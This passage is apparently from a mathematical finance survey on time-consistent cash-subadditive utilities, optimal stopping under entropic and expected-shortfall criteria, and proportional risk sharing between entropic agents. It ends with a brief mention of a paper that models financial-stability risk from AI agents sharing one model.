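An ordinary probability splits in only one way into a first-period part and later conditional probabilities, and the classical cocycle property adds the penalties for these parts. A discounted probability splits in many ways, because the agent can divide the discount between the periods. For example, a total discount of 0.85 over two periods could be 0.85 · 1, 0.92 · 0.924 (rounded), or anything in between.

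Taking the conditional mean of Z at date 1, as one would for an ordinary density, assigns the whole discount to the first period. In the example, this gives the split 0.85 · 1, which has an infinite penalty because 0.85 is below 0.9. The split 0.92 · 0.924 has zero penalty because both factors are allowed, and the same is true for any first factor from 0.9 to 0.944. The penalty for the total discount is therefore zero, and the agent is time-consistent although the classical property fails.

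The classical property fails even without ambiguity. If the discount factor is known to be 0.9 in each of two periods, the only permitted total discount factor is 0.81, and the only split between the periods that has a finite penalty is 0.9 · 0.9.

Mastrogiacomo and Rosazza Gianin had found a sufficient condition for time consistency, in which the split is prescribed in advance, but no full characterisation. Ferrari and colleagues supplied one in November 2026 by taking the cheapest split. Their infimal cocycle property reads, for dates 0, 1 and 2,

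c_{0,2}(Z) = inf over Z = Z₁Z₂ of { c_{0,1}(Z₁) + E[Z₁ c_{1,2}(Z₂)] }.

They prove that a concave, local and normalised cash-subadditive utility is time-consistent if and only if this condition holds for all triples of dates. They also prove that some split then attains the infimum. Under translation invariance, any discount in the second period has an infinite penalty, so only one split remains and the condition reduces to the classical property.

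For bounded payoffs, the theorem requires continuity from below, meaning continuity along increasing sequences of payoffs. It needs no continuity condition on L^p with p finite, the space of payoffs whose p-th power has a finite mean, because a finite, concave and monotone utility on L^p is automatically continuous. The finiteness requirement excludes entropic utility, which is minus infinity for some lognormal losses, although these belong to every such L^p. Only the version for bounded payoffs therefore covers entropic utility.

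### Why the cheapest split is the right one

One direction is proved as it was for ordinary probabilities. Combining the adversary's choices for the two periods gives a penalty formula for the two-step value, where the penalty for Z is the right side of the infimal cocycle property. If this penalty equals c_{0,2}(Z), the two-step and direct values agree.

The converse is harder. Since different penalties can give the same utility, we have to show that the cheapest split gives the smallest one. Fix Z and consider

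f(X, Z₁) = c_{0,1}(Z₁) + E[Z₁ U_{1,2}(X)] − E[ZX].

By the recursion, minimising f over Z₁ and then maximising over X gives c_{0,2}(Z). In the opposite order, maximising over X gives the penalty for the split that starts with Z₁, or infinity if no Z₂ completes it. Minimising over Z₁ then gives the smallest penalty over all splits. So the property holds if both orders give the same value.

Ky Fan's minimax theorem of 1953 allows the exchange because f is concave in X and convex in Z₁, provided Z₁ ranges over a compact set. On a finite tree, this set is always compact. In general, Ferrari and colleagues use continuity from below to show that the densities with penalties below any given bound form a weakly compact set. They apply the theorem to payoffs of size at most r, for which only such densities matter, and then let r grow. The best first-period densities converge weakly along some sequence,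 and their limit gives a split that attains the infimum.

Part of the result holds without assuming continuity. In any time-consistent family, the penalty for Z₁Z₂ is at most the penalty for the split into Z₁ and Z₂.

### Scheduling an interest rate

In continuous time, a backward equation gives a cash-subadditive utility if its driver depends suitably on the value U as well as on the exposure. The adversary then chooses an interest rate β_t at each moment, along with the drift of the Brownian motion. Ferrari and colleagues prove that the penalty for Z is the lowest expected penalty of any plan that produces Z by the final date. The infimal cocycle property is then Bellman's principle for this planning problem. The adversary chooses how much to discount by date 1, then follows the plan with the lowest expected penalty from there.

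If all rates between two bounds carry no penalty and all others are forbidden, every permitted plan has zero penalty. The property then means that one permitted plan can be followed until date 1 and any other permitted plan afterwards, which is the counterpart of rectangularity.

The choice becomes more interesting when high rates cost more. In an example that Ferrari and colleagues solve explicitly, there is no drift, and a rate β costs β²/(2θ) per unit of time, weighted by the discount so far. The parameter θ measures how seriously the agent takes high rates. The cheapest way to reach a total discount z over a period of length T makes the square root of the accumulated discount fall in a straight line, at a cost of

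2(1 − √z)² / (θT),

provided that the upper bound on rates is high enough to permit this plan.

For z = 0.85 and T = 2, the rate rises from 7.8% to 8.5%, and the two periods' discount factors are 0.9235 and 0.9204. The adversary postpones some of the discounting because the weight on the penalty falls as the discount accumulates. A constant rate would increase the total penalty by only about 0.05%, whereas applying the whole discount in the first period would double it.

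## Optimal stopping and risk sharing

Like the adversary who schedules an interest rate, the agent often has to plan over several dates, for example if she can choose when to sell. Time consistency then determines whether she will carry out the plan that now looks best to her.

Suppose she owns X and can sell it at date 1, for 0.5 if the first toss is heads and 2.5 if it is tails. The table shows what each of her four plans is worth at date 0 under three rules.

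| Plan | Expected shortfall, α = 1/2 | Nested expected shortfall, α = 1/2 | Entropic, γ = log 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep X in both cases | 1 | 0 | 1.607 |
| Keep after heads, sell after tails | 1.25 | 0 | 1.498 |
| Sell after heads, keep after tails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.264 |
| Sell in both cases | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.178 |

Under expected shortfall, the best plan is to keep X after heads and sell it after tails. The four outcomes are then 4, 0, 2.5 and 2.5, and the worst half has mean 1.25. But after heads she values X at 0, so she will sell it for 0.5. Selling in both cases is worth 0.5 to her at date 0, while X alone is worth 1, so she would have been better off without the offer.

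The entropic agent plans to keep X after either heads or tails. At date 1 she values it at 0.913 after heads and 2.994 after tails, more than the offer in each case, so she keeps it, as planned.

### Working backwards

Let S_t be the amount she receives if she sells at date t, with S_T = X at the final date. Define W_T = S_T and, for earlier dates,

W_t = max{ S_t, U_t(W_{t+1}) }.

By the dynamic programming principle, W_0 is the value of the best plan when the monetary utility is time-consistent, and she achieves it by selling as soon as S_t is at least U_t(W_{t+1}). If a plan does not sell at date 0, what remains of it at each date-1 node is worth at most W_1. By the recursion and monotonicity, the whole plan is worth at most U_0(W_1). She reaches this bound by choosing the best action at each node, because locality lets her treat the nodes separately.

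Without the recursion, a decision that raises the value at one later node and lowers it at none can still make the whole plan worse. Under expected shortfall, for example, selling after heads raises the date-1 value there from 0 to 0.5 and leaves the value after tails unchanged, but it lowers the date-0 value from 1.25 to 0.5.

The recursion guarantees that at least one optimal plan remains optimal at later dates, but others may not. Under nested expected shortfall, two plans tie at 0.5 because the worst half of the date-1 values lies entirely in the heads branch. If the agent picks the plan that keeps X after tails, she will abandon it when tails comes up, because she then values X at 2 and can sell it for 2.5. Pichler, Liu and Shapiro (2018), in *Risk averse stochastic programming*, prove that every optimal plan is time-consistent if the utilities are recursive and strictly monotone. With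 recursion alone, they can guarantee this only when the optimal plan is unique. Entropic utility is both recursive and strictly monotone.

### Binding oneself or planning around oneself

An agent who keeps direct expected shortfall can deal with her later change of mind in two ways. The first is precommitment, in which she binds herself today, for instance by giving a broker an irrevocable order to sell only after tails. This secures the 1.25, so she would pay up to 0.75 for the arrangement. The second is Siniscalchi's consistent planning, which here means only that she foresees selling in both cases and will pay up to 0.5 today to have the offer withdrawn.

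In a stopping problem, consistent planning amounts to a game between the agent and her later selves. An equilibrium is a selling rule that she never wants to break at the current date, given that she will follow it afterwards. *Time-inconsistent stopping, myopic adjustment & equilibrium stability* (Christensen and Lindensjö, 2019) studies such rules for an asset whose price moves at random among finitely many values. If the seller maximises an expected payoff, the equilibrium rules are exactly the optimal ones. If she maximises the mean minus a multiple of the variance, there may be several equilibria or none, even though she is allowed to toss a biased coin to decide whether to sell. This problem has no fixed last date. With one, as in the running example, she can always find an equilibrium by working backwards.

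An agent's initial preferences never rank an equilibrium above the best plan she could commit to. *Equilibrium concepts for time-inconsistent stopping problems in continuous time* (2019) makes the same point, but adds that there is no unique way to define the best payoff over time when preferences change. An agent who commits to the plan will regret it after heads, because she then holds a gamble that she values at 0 and cannot accept 0.5 for it.

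The equilibrium plan is sometimes riskier than the precommitted one. *Time-Consistent Asset Allocation for Risk Measures in a Lévy Market* (2023) compares the two plans for an investor with one risky asset. Under a mean-variance criterion, the equilibrium investor tends to hold less of the asset than the precommitted one over longer horizons, but under a criterion based on value at risk, she takes noticeably more risk over short horizons.

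### Stopping with a penalty

*Optimal Stopping with Dynamic Variational Preferences* (Engelage, 2009) develops the backward method for variational utilities, assuming that payoffs are bounded and that the utility is time-consistent, relevant and continuous from below. Engelage calls a process M a variational supermartingale if U_t(M_{t+1}) ≤ M_t at every date, which means that today's value of M_{t+1} never exceeds M_t. He proves by backward induction that W is the smallest variational supermartingale that never falls below S. At the final date, any other such process M satisfies M_T ≥ S_T = W_T. If M_{t+1} ≥ W_{t+1}, then M_t ≥ U_t(M_{t+1}) ≥ U_t(W_{t+1}). Since M_t ≥ S_t as well, it follows that M_t ≥ W_t.

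The earliest optimal rule is to stop the first time S_t = W_t. The same rule works without a final date, and the value is then the limit of the finite-horizon values as the horizon grows.

One example is an American put, the right to sell a share at a fixed price at any date up to expiry. The share price rises or falls by a fixed percentage each period. The holder thinks the chance of a rise lies in some interval, and her penalty is relative entropy, with the top of that interval as the reference. Since the put gains when the share falls, her worst case is the highest chance of a rise. The reference measure already assigns that chance and has no penalty, so she exercises exactly as if she were sure the reference measure was correct.

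For instance, let the share start at 100 and move by 10% in each of two periods, with a chance of a rise between 0.4 and 0.6. The put allows her to sell at 100, and there is no interest. If the price falls to 90, she can exercise for 10 or wait for a payoff of 1 after a rise or 19 after a fall. Under the least favourable chance of a rise, 0.6, waiting is worth 0.6·1 + 0.4·19 = 8.2, so she exercises. If the chance of a rise were known to be 0.4, waiting would be worth 11.8 and she would wait. After a first rise to 110 the put is worth 0.4, so its value at date 0 is 0.6·0.4 + 0.4·10 = 4.24.

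The example is easy because the penalty vanishes, and Engelage compares it to a self-fulfilling prophecy. For a call, which gives the right to buy, the worst measure makes price rises less likely and incurs a penalty for departing from the reference measure. The size of the departure depends on the current share price, so successive price moves are dependent under the worst measure, although they are independent under the reference.

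When the penalty is non-zero, the worst measure alone does not determine when an agent stops. In the entropic case, the mean of X under its worst measure is 0.235 after heads and 2.031 after tails. Someone who believed this measure and maximised her expected payoff would sell X for 0.5 after heads or 2.5 after tails. The entropic agent keeps X because she counts the penalty as part of its value. Engelage notes that an agent with a penalty never stops earlier than someone who believes the worst measure. Under a worst-case rule, where the penalty is zero, the two behave the same way.

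He also states a minimax theorem, by which it makes no difference whether the agent or the adversary chooses first. The theorem holds if the penalty stops accumulating when she sells, but it fails for the penalty in his statement, which covers the whole remaining period. After heads, an adversary who has to choose first assigns a probability of 1/8 to the payoff of 4. The mean of X is then 0.5, the same as the offer, and adding the penalty of 0.456 gives a total of 0.956. An agent who chooses first gets only 0.913, though she could reach 0.956 if she were allowed to sell about 30% of X and keep the rest.

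### Splitting a risk between two agents

Selling part of a position shares its risk with the buyer. Suppose two entropic agents with risk aversions γ₁ and γ₂ divide X, so that agent 1 receives Y and agent 2 receives X − Y. A split is Pareto-optimal if no other split makes one agent better off without making the other worse off. By translation invariance, a sure payment from one agent to the other lowers the payer's utility and raises the recipient's by the amount paid, so the Pareto-optimal splits are those that maximise the sum of the agents' utilities.

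For any Y and any measure Q, the penalty formula gives

U¹(Y) + U²(X − Y) ≤ E_Q[Y] + H(Q|P)/γ₁ + E_Q[X − Y] + H(Q|P)/γ₂ = E_Q[X] + (1/γ₁ + 1/γ₂) H(Q|P).

Minimising the right side over Q gives the entropic value of X for a single agent whose risk aversion γ satisfies

1/γ = 1/γ₁ + 1/γ₂.

No split can be worth more than this, and Y = (γ/γ₁)X attains it. Since γ₁Y = γX, agent 1's value is the fraction γ/γ₁ of the joint value. Agent 2 receives the remaining fraction, γ/γ₂, of both the payoff and the joint value. Each agent's share of X is thus proportional to her risk tolerance 1/γᵢ, and together they behave like one agent whose tolerance is the sum of theirs.

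For example, let γ₁ = log 2 and let agent 2 be half as risk averse as agent 1. Agent 1 should hold one third of X, which is worth 0.912 to her, and agent 2 should hold two thirds, which is worth 1.824 to him. The total is 2.736, whereas agent 1 alone values all of X at 1.607. If she owns X, she will sell two thirds of it for any price above 0.695, and he will pay up to 1.824. The price determines how they divide the gain of 1.129.

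The shares depend only on the ratio of the risk aversions, so the split remains optimal after either toss and the agents have no reason to renegotiate. Adding partners also brings the joint value closer to the mean. For example, ten agents with γ = log 2 together value X at 3.55. An entropic insurer gains by spreading one risk over many insurers, but not by adding independent risks to its own books.

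Pauline Barrieu and Nicole El Karoui had found the proportional split for entropic agents, and *Pricing, Hedging and Optimally Designing Derivatives Via Minimization of Risk Measures* (2007) extends it to a wider class. In this class, an agent with risk tolerance r values X at r·U(X/r), where U is any concave monetary utility. Two agents with the same U should again divide X in proportion to their tolerances. If U is coherent, r cancels, so both agents value X the same way and gain nothing by sharing it. *Quadratic BSDEs with jumps* (2014) recovers the entropic result when information can also arrive in jumps.

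### Sharing over several dates

When payments fall due at several dates, the agents must also decide how much each of them receives at each date. *Dynamic Pareto Optima in Multi-Period Pure-Exchange Economies* (Tam, Ghossoub and Pesenti, 2026) studies this problem for agents with time-consistent monetary risk measures. The agents pool their payments at each date and divide the total.

If the agents care only about their date-0 values, translation invariance means that Pareto optimality determines the total each agent receives over time, but not when they receive it. Suppose that agent 1 gives agent 2 an extra 5 at date 1 and takes back 5 at date 2. Neither date-0 value changes, but after the date-1 payment agent 1 is due 5 more than before and agent 2 is due 5 less.

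Tam and colleagues add requirements for later dates. At every date, each agent must value her remaining payments at least as highly as those she would have without sharing. No other allocation that satisfies this condition may be at least as good for everyone at every date and better for someone at some date. They prove that agents can find all such allocations by working backwards. On a finite tree, the split of the next date's total at each node, together with what the agents have already agreed for later dates, must maximise the sum of their values at that node.

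Suppose agent 1 owns X and has the same partner as before. They start with the second toss. At date 2, the partner takes two thirds of X and pays agent 1 an amount they can calculate once they know the first toss. Her remaining third is worth 0.518 after heads and 1.456 after tails, compared with 0.913 and 2.994 for the whole of X, so he must pay her at least 0.395 after heads and 1.538 after tails. They then share the risk of the first toss in the same proportions through a further payment at date 1.

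The requirement at later dates suits partners who can leave the agreement at any time, but it is too strong for contracts that a court will enforce. An insurer that collects a premium at date 1 and covers claims at date 2 can only lose money on the contract once it has the premium. It would then be better off without the contract, so the requirement excludes this ordinary form of insurance, however high the premium.

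These results also assume that the agents can write any contract they like. Kardaras and colleagues study a market in which agents can insure each other against one source of news but not against another. Trade then generally fails to reach a Pareto-optimal split, and one can no longer find prices by treating the agents as a single agent with their combined tolerance. They prove that a unique equilibrium exists if the agents' risky endowments are small, the horizon is short, or many similar agents share the total. The proof depends on translation invariance, which lets them solve the problem backwards.

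### A model of AI agents in finance

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model the harm from many AI agents that rely on the same underlying model. They measure this harm with an entropic risk measure because it is time-consistent. Expected shortfall is not, and in their two-period example its nested version is 49% higher than expected shortfall calculated directly. The entropic measure is infinite if severe harm is too likely, so they need to cap the harm from a single event to guarantee a finite value.
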